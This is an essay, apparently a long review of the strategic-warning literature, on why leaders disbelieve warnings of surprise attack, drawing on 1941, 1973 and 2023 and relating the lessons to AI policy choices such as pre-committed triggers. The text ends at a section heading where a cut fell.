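# Why warnings of surprise attack go unheeded, and what that implies for AI policy

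## Strategic warning and the ways it can fail

A surprise attack is a military strike that the victim's leaders did not expect, or did not expect at that time, in that place or by that method. Historians and political scientists have studied such attacks closely since the early 1960s, and most of their work centres on three cases. In June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, although according to Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982), Stalin had abundant warning of German intentions. On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft and submarines attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. According to Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, the US defence establishment did not suspect the Japanese force's presence at all. In October 1973, on the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose leaders had received warnings but hesitated to mobilise.

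In all three cases, people disagree about whether the victims lacked the information they needed or their leaders had it and didn't believe it. The two explanations call for different remedies. If information was missing, a government should spend more on intelligence collection. If leaders disbelieved the information they had, they may disbelieve additional reports too, and the money would do more good in protections that work whether or not a minister takes the threat seriously.

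Governments now face a version of that choice over artificial intelligence. Some warnings concern a rival state pulling ahead, and others concern harm from the AI systems themselves. In June 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). An official who reads that warning can order more testing and spying to check it, or can start acting as if it were true. The record of surprise attack is evidence about which of those responses tends to fail.

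### What counts as a warning

Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is developing, early enough for a government to change its policy or the posture of its forces, and usually without a date or place. The agencies' statement of June 2026, for example, gave a capability and a rough time horizon but no attacker or target. Tactical warning is notice of a specific, imminent attack, with some indication of time, place or method. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts an example from 1942, when American naval codebreakers concluded that the Japanese were planning a major attack on the base at Midway Island.

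Practitioners draw the line between strategic and tactical warning in different places. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo called a warning tactical once the attacking forces are in motion or nobody can call them back. She had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, and thought that a warning this late is useful mainly to military commanders. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, called a warning tactical if it concerns a particular incident, with its perpetrator, target and timing, and strategic if it concerns a change in the level or character of a danger. A spy's report of an exact attack date six months away would therefore be strategic for Grabo and tactical for Davis. Proctor reviewed the literature in *The Warning Renaissance* (2024) and found so little consensus that he recommended phasing out both terms.

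The distinction between strategic and tactical surprise is useful at least for showing how much a government can know and still be caught out. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, both Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were tactical surprises by the CIA's definition. The US government had long known of Japan's designs on the Pacific, but it did not know that bombers were on their way to Hawaii.

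Receptivity is the readiness of decision-makers to hear a warning, believe it and let it change what they do. The weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 come close to a controlled comparison. American intelligence predicted the invasion in detail and the Biden administration accepted the prediction. The French and German governments heard it from the Americans again and again and stayed unconvinced, to the point, Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary*, that the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians came and had to get out overland. (The Europeans presumably saw less of the raw material, so receptivity was not the only difference.)

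The terms signals and noise come from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the book most later writers start from. Signals are evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is irrelevant or misleading evidence. They are easy to tell apart after the event. The Phoenix memo of 2001, which flagged an "inordinate number" of people of interest at Arizona flight schools, was a signal. A former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA recalls it in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The rumours, cranks and planted stories that reach analysts in any crisis are noise.

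A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the predicted event, either because the warning was wrong or because somebody prevented the event. In May 1973 the Israeli command rated an Arab attack more likely than it would in October, and no attack came. A mistaken warning and a successful one can look the same, since an attacker who sees that the defender is ready may call off the attack. Ikani quotes the view that most successful warnings appear to be false alarms.

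### The chain a warning must pass

A warning is useful only if six things happen. The threat has to leave traces, someone has to collect them, and an analyst has to interpret them correctly. That interpretation has to reach someone with authority, who has to believe it and act in time. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

Some threats leave little evidence. An army has to move tanks and fuel, but a decision to attack can be known to only a few people, and Grabo observes that a government must take few political steps before it goes to war. The Japanese avoided any that might have led Americans to expect an attack on Hawaii. Deception can also add false evidence. Similar secrecy is a concern with AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) assumes that other countries would try to hide any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage, and judges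 the current effort in the US national laboratories and defence establishment too small to avoid strategic surprise.

Collection fails when the traces exist but nobody gathers them. American codebreakers broke JN-25, a key Japanese naval code, only after Pearl Harbor, so whatever those messages might have given away was out of reach in December 1941. Errors at a later stage, assessment, can also cause gaps in collection, because people look hardest where they already expect something. Grabo argues that the reconnaissance available in Hawaii could have found the Japanese task force if commanders had used all of it to search, and she attributes lapses of this kind to poor assessment of the threat.

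Warning can also fail when analysts have the evidence but misread it, usually by fitting it to what they already think. Scholars of the 1973 war call such a settled belief about an enemy "the conception", after the Israeli case. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts in Vietnam detected a Communist build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the holiday (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*). In September 1962, the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis explains that they did not know how badly informed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was about the seriousness of American warnings against it. More reports do not reliably help, and Grabo thinks they may even hurt, because abundant confirming evidence makes an analyst wonder why an enemy who wants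 surprise is being so obvious.

A correct warning must then reach the people who can act on it. Before September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. A warning can also fail simply because it arrives late. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of the attack, when, as Ikani reports from Wohlstetter's account, effective military and naval action may no longer have been feasible. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the news shocked US policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow the same progress in published papers and patents. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute much of the surprise to officials and researchers not talking to each other often enough. On their account, secrecy had little to do with the shock, so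 the case gives little support to the idea that better spying would prevent the next one.

A leader who receives a warning may still discount it, and this is less foolish than it looks in hindsight. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was wrong only twice. Anyone who always predicts that a rare event won't happen will nearly always be right, but will be wrong when it matters. Whether leaders believe a warning also depends on who gives it. French officials in 2022 remembered what American intelligence had told them about Iraq. David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, had given a mistaken warning in May 1973, and in October he could no longer persuade his colleagues.

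Warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, are especially likely to be disbelieved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss its dangers as science fiction because they have no concrete evidence or experience to go on. The paper adds that the same complacency may make a preventive war between AI rivals less likely. However, government agencies issued the cyber warning of June 2026, so disbelief evidently varies across governments and dangers.

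Policymakers may believe a warning and still not act on it. On Davis's reading of the public record, intelligence officers gave strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States before 11 September 2001, and policymakers believed them. They did not take protective measures to match the threat, because these would have cost money, inconvenienced the public and upset established interests. Leaders sometimes have a better reason for holding back. Israeli leaders in 1973 feared that mobilisation would damage the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, and Stalin believed that he could avert a German attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. Grabo treats this as a real dilemma, since a large alert may deter an attacker who has not yet decided to strike, or may set off the strike it was supposed to prevent.

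Governments usually get a run of reports over months, each a little firmer or vaguer than the last, and rarely one clear warning. Betts's 1978 article argues that analysis and decision interact rather than happening in sequence, so leaders' expectations shape what analysts look for long before a report is delivered. Ikani groups these problems into three dimensions (analysis, communication and political receptivity) and scores each on a scale from full success to complete failure.

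What counts as a successful warning also depends on where one ends the chain. Ikani classes the American warning of 2022 as a success, even though the invasion went ahead, because the administration understood and accepted the warning. Davis thinks warning analysis should aim to limit damage, and by that standard a warning that policymakers believe but don't act on achieves very little.

### Three positions on what goes wrong

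Most of these links failed at once at Pearl Harbor, which is one reason the argument about it has lasted. A historian can correctly blame the unread code, the unused aircraft, the noise or the late message. It is harder to say which single repair would have changed the outcome, and the literature gives three broad answers.

The most familiar explanation for why warnings fail is that leaders did not believe them. Betts's 1982 book states that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to warn. In 1976 Michael Handel wrote about perception and deception in the Yom Kippur War, and he later developed a general theory of surprise. *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*, in Military Strategy Magazine, applies that theory to the Hamas attack of 2023. Janice Gross Stein examined the Israeli estimates and decisions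 of 1973 in a 1980 article. Ephraim Kam's *Surprise Attack: The Victim's Perspective* (1988) looked at the problem from inside the victim's government, and Uri Bar-Joseph returned to the Yom Kippur War in a 2005 book. These writers do not all blame the same people. Bar-Joseph largely blames the heads of Israeli military intelligence, so "leaders" in this debate has to include senior intelligence officers as well as politicians.

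Others argue instead that the intelligence was not good enough. The main advocate of this view is Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compared failures with successes and found that defenders stop attacks when they have precise, tactical-level intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen to it. More imagination and cleverer analysis of vague reports did not make the difference. His second condition partly supports the other side, since even precise intelligence needs a receptive decision-maker. The two sides still disagree about whether leaders ignore good warnings or mostly ignore warnings too general to use.

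A third group would prefer plans that work whichever side of that dispute is right. Wohlstetter ended her book by telling defence planners that "we cannot count on strategic warning", which the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence* quotes as one of her enduring lessons. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and 1973 to make a related case against military plans that wait for certainty. If good intelligence is often missing, and leaders often disbelieve it when they have it, then a defence that relies on leaders receiving and believing a warning will often fail, and planners should build one that can work without warning.

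### Responses fixed in advance

That third view leads to the idea of a pre-committed response, an action that a government decides on before a warning arrives. One form is a triggered response, which starts when a stated condition is met. It requires a signal, but officials don't have to decide at that point whether to believe it. The other form is a standing measure, which is always in place and so doesn't depend on anyone receiving or believing a signal.

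Davis compares national defence to protecting a house. The owner cannot know when a burglar will come, but standing measures such as good locks and outdoor lights work every night regardless. A burglar alarm is a triggered response, which goes off when a window breaks, without anyone having to persuade the owner. In AI policy, a rule requiring a company to halt training once a model passes a stated test of hacking ability would be a triggered response. Keeping a power grid's controls off the public internet would be a standing measure, as useful against a human intruder as against a machine. The rehearsed response plans that Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend are neither unless someone also sets the condition that puts them into effect, because otherwise an official must first believe that the time has come to use them.

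A standing measure bypasses all six links in the chain. A trigger bypasses only belief and the hesitation after it, so it still needs traces, collection, a correct reading and a message that gets through. Grabo thinks that a judgment in early December 1941 giving even a 10 per cent probability of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. Under a rule to disperse at 10 per cent, nobody would have had to convince an admiral, but an analyst would still have had to make the estimate. Keeping the fleet dispersed at all times would have removed the need for an estimate too.

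Standing measures have drawbacks too. The homeowner pays for the locks every year without knowing whether anyone will ever try the door, and may also have to put up with ridicule from the family. Triggers are less of a burden in quiet times but do more harm when they misfire, particularly if a rival could mistake the response for preparation to attack. Both still depend on belief, because somebody has to take the general danger seriously enough to adopt them. On Davis's reading, policymakers in 2001 believed in the general danger and still did not pay for protection against it.

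## Leaders who were warned and did not believe it

In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that the major failures of attack warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and much less from analysts who miss the relevant facts. Leaders, he argued, often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), Betts criticised other scholars for concentrating on how to get better warning, when the harder problem is getting governments to respond to the warning they already have. His 1982 book compared cases from the Second World War onwards and found that all the sudden attacks came after long periods of tension, in which the victim's leaders knew that war was possible. They were wrong about whether it would happen now, and there are nearly always respectable reasons to think it won't. For instance,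 attackers may postpone, so a report that correctly gave the original date can look like a mistake a week later.

Ephraim Kam's 1988 book traces the same problem from the single analyst through the small group and the organisation to the political leadership. According to Shapira's *Early Warning Revisited* (2025), Kam divides surprise into three parts: events depart from what the victim expected, the victim has not prepared for an attack at that time and place, and the victim cannot respond effectively once it begins. Shapira, a retired Israeli intelligence colonel, also uses the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise. A situational surprise is an unexpected move that still fits the victim's picture of the world, while a fundamental surprise contradicts that picture, including the victim's idea of its own strength. Warnings of a fundamental surprise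 are presumably harder to believe, because accepting one means giving up many other beliefs.

### Stalin and the German invasion of 1941

Moscow received many warnings of the German invasion. According to Stine's (1974) review of Barton Whaley's book *Codeword Barbarossa*, Whaley listed 84 separate reports believed to have reached Soviet intelligence. In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a later book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, Steury (2006) gives the figure as 87 "by one count". Both numbers probably overstate the evidence a little. Steury points out that some supposed warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940, were not necessarily connected with an invasion, and many others may have repeated the same rumours.

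The better reports came from people in a position to know. Rudolf von Scheliha, a German diplomat who spied for the Soviet Union, reported in December 1940 that Hitler planned to declare war in March 1941. By the end of February he was giving a provisional date of 20 May, according to a History News Network review of Murphy's book. Soviet sources in Bucharest, Budapest, Sofia and Rome supported him, as did Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo whom the German ambassador there trusted. In April an informant in Prague correctly predicted an invasion in the second half of June. Churchill, Roosevelt and even the German ambassador in Moscow also gave warnings.

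Germany could not hide millions of men on the Soviet border, so German officials gave false explanations for the build-up. At first they leaked word that the troops were on manoeuvres for the invasion of Britain. If two secret letters reprinted by Murphy are genuine, Hitler told Stalin much the same and gave his word of honour that Germany would not attack. By the spring of 1941 the story was that Germany wanted to force concessions from the Soviet Union. According to an unsigned account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Hermann Göring told indiscreet British contacts that he had drawn up a list of demands for Moscow, while Joseph Goebbels's staff spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Stalin came to expect an ultimatum before any attack, which would give him time to bargain.

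The ultimatum story worked so well because it could also explain evidence that arrived later. An army massing to invade looks the same from across the border as one massing to extort concessions, so each new division that Soviet scouts reported fitted blackmail as well as war. Stalin also doubted an invasion because he thought that Hitler would not open a second front before defeating Britain, that Germany needed Soviet supplies that a war would cut off, and that Britain had reason to invent the threat of a German-Soviet war because it wanted one. Britain did want such a war and Germany was short of supplies, but Stalin was wrong to conclude that Hitler would therefore hold back.

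Stalin feared provoking Germany partly because he suspected that German officers were trying to manufacture an incident that would force Hitler into war. He therefore kept his troops out of their firing positions, forbade Soviet planes to fly within six miles of the frontier and let German reconnaissance flights pass. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing loading or unloading. This was a sign that war was close, but Stalin ordered the port to let the ships go because Hitler might use their detention to justify an attack.

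Stalin rejected clear warnings for about three weeks, much less than the year that the counts of 84 and 87 suggest. By 21 June at least fourteen specific dates for the invasion had passed. Some had probably been right when the spies sent them, because Hitler had told his army to be ready by 15 May and then postponed the attack, but Stalin could not know that. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the Russian historian Kirill Anderson says that the Soviet leadership knew Germany was preparing for war but not when it would start. In a master's thesis, *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, Czak (2014) found that the combined reports of the three Soviet intelligence services were muddled and easy to discount until about the beginning of June. After that the reports agreed, and Stalin still did not believe them. Czak adds that Germany would probably have noticed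 a response that late.

Steury is harsher. He allows that the warnings were of mixed quality, but concludes that the intelligence departments served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring the warnings. That seems generous to Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, who suppressed or altered reports that clashed with Stalin's views. In June 1941 Golikov reported 120 to 122 German divisions opposite the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 opposite Britain, which made Germany's forces look evenly split. In fact about 200 divisions faced the Soviet Union, 154 of them German. Stalin's disbelief had corrupted analysis that might have changed his mind. Golikov had a motive for caution, since his predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had lost the post after insisting on telling Stalin the truth. By the end of October 1941 Proskurov had been shot on the regime's orders.

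On the evening before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, a German soldier crossed the frontier and said that the attack would begin within hours. Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, and Timoshenko, the defence commissar, went to the Kremlin to urge Stalin to mobilise. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict, and Timoshenko answered that he thought the defector was telling the truth. Zhukov later recalled that they did not tell Stalin outright that he was wrong because they might leave the building for "coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. Stalin eventually approved an alert that still warned commanders against provocations, and many units had not received it when the bombing began. He did take the danger somewhat seriously, since he had ordered Moscow's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent readiness that afternoon.

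Terror explains why Stalin's subordinates kept quiet, but it does not fully explain why he believed Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Many British officials, who had nothing to fear from Beria, believed the same thing, and continued to believe it even after British codebreakers had decrypted German war orders.

### The Yom Kippur War of 1973

At the start of 1973, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This assumption, known as the conception, had good evidence behind it. Senior Egyptian officers, whose conversations Israel intercepted, said repeatedly that they would not attack until the Soviet Union delivered advanced aircraft, as Stein (2024) recounts in *Bringing Politics Back In*. But President Anwar Sadat had changed his mind. In October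 1972 he told his generals to plan a limited war with the weapons they already had, and he dismissed the war minister, who objected. The absence of the aircraft was therefore no longer a reason to think Egypt would not attack.

By early October 1973 Israel could see the Egyptian and Syrian armies in position. Egypt had five infantry divisions along the Suez Canal, and Israeli air photographs taken on 4 October showed more artillery there than ever before. Syria had filled its forward positions opposite the Golan Heights. King Hussein of Jordan had come secretly to Israel on 25 September to tell the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were ready to attack. Then the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria.

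Israeli analysts had a harmless explanation for nearly all of this. Egypt was holding a large annual exercise, and analysts had been right in May when they called an earlier Egyptian exercise harmless. Syria feared an Israeli strike after losing about a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September. The departure of the Soviet families was harder to explain, but it could mean a quarrel between Moscow and its allies. On 5 October military intelligence issued a long summary that listed the alarming details one by one. In its last lines, Yona Bandman, the senior analyst for Egypt, judged the likelihood of war to be low. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, had meanwhile written two papers arguing that the exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior had not passed them on.

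Stein shows that Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, repeatedly asked why the intelligence chiefs were so sure. Dayan went to the northern border, questioned the commanders there and insisted on reinforcements. But military intelligence's "special means of collection" reassured them both. The system could listen to conversations among the most senior officials in Cairo. Meir had learned about it on a visit to its base in 1972, and she later testified that it gave her confidence that war would not start without a warning.

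The system was off. After Egypt discovered one of the devices a few months before the war, only the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, could authorise the system's use. On 4 October, under pressure from his own officers, he allowed a test and then had the system switched off again. When his superiors asked the next day what it was picking up, he replied that the lines were "absolutely quiet". He did not switch it back on until the morning of the attack. According to Bar-Joseph's 2005 book on the war, Zeira also withheld until that morning an intercepted Iraqi message saying that the Soviets were evacuating because of the coming attack. Stein says that nobody has ever explained why Zeira misled his superiors about the system.

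Israel's failure to anticipate the 1973 attack is hard to blame on politicians or on poor intelligence collection. Israel had built a device that might have settled whether war was coming, but the man who controlled it was sure there would be no war and had turned it off. The leaders who did ask were relying on the absence of warnings from that device.

The last warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to Sadat who was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In London, late on 5 October, he told the Mossad's chief, Zvi Zamir, that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day towards evening. Zamir believed him, and Meir's government spent part of the following morning arguing about how many reservists to call up. The attack came at two in the afternoon, hours earlier than Marwan had said. Zeira later maintained that Marwan was a double agent. The government did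 act once a warning named the day, but by then it had almost no time.

In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski proposed an explanation for why the intelligence officers resisted the warnings for so long. They used newly available evidence to argue that leading figures in Israeli intelligence had a high need for closure, Kruglanski's term for the wish to have a definite answer to a question, almost any answer, rather than ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure settle quickly on an available answer and then freeze on it, so that new information has little effect. On this account, the analysts froze on the conventional wisdom that an attack was unlikely.

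Zeira disliked long, inconclusive discussions and thought that an intelligence chief owed his commander a clear, unambiguous estimate, even though such an estimate is more misleading when it is wrong. Bandman was known for resisting changes to his drafts. These habits fit the theory well, but the evidence for them is testimony about character, much of it from colleagues who knew how events had turned out, and no one had measured either man's need for closure before the war. Armies that see attacks coming also have decisive officers. The theory does explain why able people became no less certain as the signs of attack accumulated, which laziness or stupidity would not explain.

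### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after that war began, several thousand Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into Israel at more than a hundred places. They overran the headquarters of the division that guarded the border, along with more than 22 villages. Hamas and its allies killed around 1,200 people, by Israel's count, and took about 250 hostages.

In 2023, the prevailing belief was that Israel had deterred Hamas from attacking, and that Hamas could not mount a large attack anyway. The main evidence for deterrence was that Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023. Stein notes that this was much weaker than the evidence for the conception of 1973, when Israeli analysts had the words of Egyptian officers. In 2023 they were inferring Hamas's intentions from its inaction, while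 Hamas staged conversations that it knew Israel would overhear.

In April 2022 Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence arm, obtained a Hamas attack plan that the Israelis named "Jericho Walls". It called for an opening barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns on the border fence, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles who would seize outposts and villages. It gave no date, though officers understood that Hamas would choose a Sabbath or a holiday. The commanders of Unit 8200, the Gaza Division and Southern Command all received briefings on the plan, as did Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence. They judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. Commanders later said that they had sent a report up the chain of command, but it never reached the offices of the chief of staff, the defence minister or the prime minister. Herzi Halevi,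 who was chief of staff when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, heard of the plan two weeks into the war, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* (2025).

The lookouts, young women soldiers who watched the border on screens, saw Hamas rehearsing. They reported daily drone flights within 300 metres of the fence and a training camp with an exact replica of an Israeli armed observation post. One of them wrote to her superior that the exercises matched the Jericho Walls plan and that Hamas now had forces able to carry it out. She added that the army would probably not be able to give enough warning and should work out how to limit the damage. Senior officers set the reports aside. On 19 September the Gaza Division distributed a report describing Hamas units practising raids and hostage-taking on mock outposts, but its intelligence officials remained convinced that a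 major ground attack had "no chance" of happening.

Southern Command did take one warning seriously. Around Yom Kippur, on 24 and 25 September, some of its officers thought a limited raid so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but they sent extra infantry to the border and alerted the air force. When no attack came, officers concluded that the show of readiness had deterred Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, and the extra forces left. This account comes from Israeli press reports, and the army denied that it had received any warnings or considered a pre-emptive strike.

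On the night of 6 October, an intelligence officer learned that a Hamas commander seemed to be preparing a raid, and hundreds of mobile phones in Gaza switched to Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers conferred by telephone at midnight and again at about three, when the head of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, joined them. Both times they agreed that Hamas was training or, at worst, planning an isolated kidnapping. They put a few special teams on alert and did not tell the prime minister. A technical collection system in Unit 8200 was down from eleven that evening until five in the morning. For reasons nobody has established, word of the fault did not reach the senior commanders, so for a second time Israeli officers were reassured by the lack of warning from a system that was not working.

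Stein thinks that accounts like this one, of biased analysts and a rigid hierarchy, leave out the politicians. She argues that political priorities decide which warnings a leader challenges. The coalition that Benjamin Netanyahu formed in December 2022 depended on two far-right parties whose main aim was to settle and hold the West Bank. A quiet Hamas ruling Gaza suited that aim because it weakened the rival Palestinian Authority and let the government send its soldiers elsewhere. So nobody in the cabinet had a reason to ask how the generals knew that Hamas was deterred.

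Netanyahu responded differently to warnings that did threaten the coalition's plans. In March and July 2023 Amit Sa'ar, who headed the research division of military intelligence, wrote to him that the bitter conflict over the government's judicial reform was making Israel look weak and tempting Iran, Hizballah and Hamas to attack. The head of Shin Bet also told Netanyahu that war was coming. Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated, regarded them as meddling in politics, and let it be known that in future he wanted detailed information with any prediction of war, which strategic warning by its nature can rarely provide.

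The best evidence in Stein's article is that Netanyahu doubted the warnings but accepted reassurance from the same services. If he had simply distrusted his intelligence chiefs, he would have doubted both. But the alarming message came with an implied demand to drop a law, during a dispute in which reserve pilots were threatening not to serve, and it named three possible attackers but no plan. Haliva, the chief of the service that sent it, also said publicly that May that Hamas saw little purpose in fighting. Netanyahu could therefore have had reasons to doubt the warning besides its inconvenience to his coalition.

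Stein also notes that on the morning of the attack Israel had about 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks on the Gaza border, four or five battalions facing Hizballah in the north, and 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank. She reads this distribution as reflecting the government's priorities. It also matched what the army believed about Hamas. She does not claim that the politicians caused that belief, only that it fit their priorities so well that no one had a motive to examine the two separately.

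Official findings since then largely support the view that the army had the information and misread it. In February 2025 the army published its own investigations, and an official spoke of a "complete failure" that began with a gross underestimate of Hamas (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). In November 2025 a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, finished reviewing 25 of these inquiries and interviewing 80 officials. According to its official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the surprise did not come from "a lack of information", and the direct intelligence, properly analysed, should have led to an alert. The panel listed a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Walls among six causes (Israel Today, 2025). Later that month the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers (Connor,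 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*).

Other findings fit less well with the thesis that Israel knew enough. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice before, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and that neither Shin Bet nor military intelligence noticed at the time. Investigators told a committee under another retired general, Roni Numa, that the detailed version of the plan turned up only about a month after April 2022, slightly later than in Stein's account. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Numa blamed reliance on technology.

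All these bodies examined the army. Helm (2026) noted in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that no state commission had examined the government by the third anniversary of the attack. Netanyahu and Ronen Bar, who headed Shin Bet at the time, give conflicting accounts. Stein calls her own evidence suggestive, not definitive, and no official body has yet tested the part about the politicians.

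### Four kinds of disbelief

"They did not believe it" can mean at least four different things, which the literature often conflates. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Wishful thinking means believing something because you need it to be true. It is most plausible as an explanation for 1941. The Red Army was in the middle of a long reorganisation, and Stalin had shot or imprisoned many of its experienced commanders. He needed another year, and a German ultimatum would have given him a chance to gain it. Israel's wish in 1973 was milder. Michael Handel, whose work on that war Shapira summarises, observed that victims of surprise often prefer things as they are and assume that the enemy does too. Israel held the territory it had won in 1967 and had little reason to want a change.

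Unlike wishful thinkers, people with a need for closure want a definite answer and hardly care which one. Zeira and Bandman are the clearest examples. Officers of the Gaza Division seem to have had a similar need in 2023, since they described a major ground attack as impossible, when calling it unlikely would have left room for a few precautions. Stalin fits this explanation badly. He tolerated contradictory reports for months and treated every ambiguity as further proof of a plot to deceive him.

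Group pressure can silence people who privately doubt the prevailing view. The clearest example is Southern Command in 2023, where one officer said "everyone toed the same line". Other officers told reporters that they were afraid to speak frankly to their seniors, and several lookouts blamed male chauvinism for the way commanders brushed them off. The two telephone conferences on the last night also look like group pressure, though people who sincerely agreed would have sounded much the same. In Moscow, people feared one man, and a better-designed meeting would not have helped.

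The fourth explanation is political. A leader may discount a warning because accepting it would mean giving up something he values, which is Stein's account of Netanyahu in the summer of 2023. This explanation overlaps with wishful thinking, but it more specifically predicts that leaders will scrutinise warnings that demand a sacrifice and accept reassurance with little question. Netanyahu's behaviour fits that prediction, but Meir's does not, since she and Dayan kept questioning an estimate that would have spared them a costly mobilisation a few weeks before an election. They were misled anyway, which shows that even leaders who question reassurance depend on honest answers from their subordinates.

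Each of the three cases needs more than one explanation. Stein finds that psychology, organisation and politics reinforced one another in 2023, and the same is true of 1941 once Golikov's edited reports are taken into account. The combination also affected what intelligence was collected. In 2023 military intelligence had stopped gathering much information on the intentions of Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders, because its officers were sure that Hamas was deterred, and only three junior people remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. Any extra funding would have gone to the officers who made those cuts.

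### Why Betts expected reforms to disappoint

Betts's 1978 article is best known for arguing that the reorganisations governments undertake after a disaster will not solve the problem. He argued that some remedies would take more time than leaders have. Betts had briefly held a junior post on the staff of the US National Security Council and recalled that even he could not read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. Other remedies correct one fault but encourage the opposite one. Showing leaders more raw reports might have helped in Israel in 1973, when officials disregarded raw signs of war because finished analysis contradicted them. But a US Senate committee found that American officials went wrong over the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they focused on the latest raw data and neglected the analysis.

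A devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, is easy to dismiss because everyone knows that objecting is the job. If the advocate objects routinely, colleagues listen politely and carry on, even when the objection is right. If leaders appoint an advocate only when they feel unsure, they will not have one when they are confidently wrong. Betts was no more hopeful about letting rival agencies argue in front of the leader. Giving every side equal resources strengthens mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and a president who is not an expert has trouble judging between experts who disagree. Planning for the worst case, another common proposal, is expensive, can alarm the enemy, and produces false alerts.

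After the 1973 war, the scholar Avi Shlaim discussed proposals for repairing Israeli intelligence, including a special adviser to the prime minister, more independence for civilian agencies and a central unit to evaluate evidence. Betts matched each proposal with an American body that already existed or had recently existed, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a special research unit to challenge the consensus from inside, and the unit still existed in October 2023. Stein concludes that governments have tried institutional dissent repeatedly and that it has failed each time, because hierarchy and routine wear it down. Any successes would be hard to see, but in October 2023 the unit failed to prevent the kind of surprise it was created to prevent.

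Betts expected reform to improve the odds a little, and he ended his article by recommending "tolerance for disaster", by which he meant accepting that some warnings will always fail. Israel's Northern Command offers some support for this modest hope. Its officers regularly argued with military intelligence about what Hizballah's leader intended, while their counterparts in the south did not argue about Hamas. Both commands belonged to the same army and worked with the same intelligence directorate, so such organisations can develop a habit of argument. Nobody knows whether that habit would have caught an attack, because Hizballah did not launch one that morning.

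## The rival view that the intelligence was not good enough

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, someone in the victim's government had a report naming the attacker and, eventually, the day. No one in Washington or Hawaii had such a report about Pearl Harbor. Writers who blame surprise on poor intelligence therefore rely heavily on that attack, although the best-known account of misread warnings, by Roberta Wohlstetter, is also based on it.

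### What the United States had in 1941

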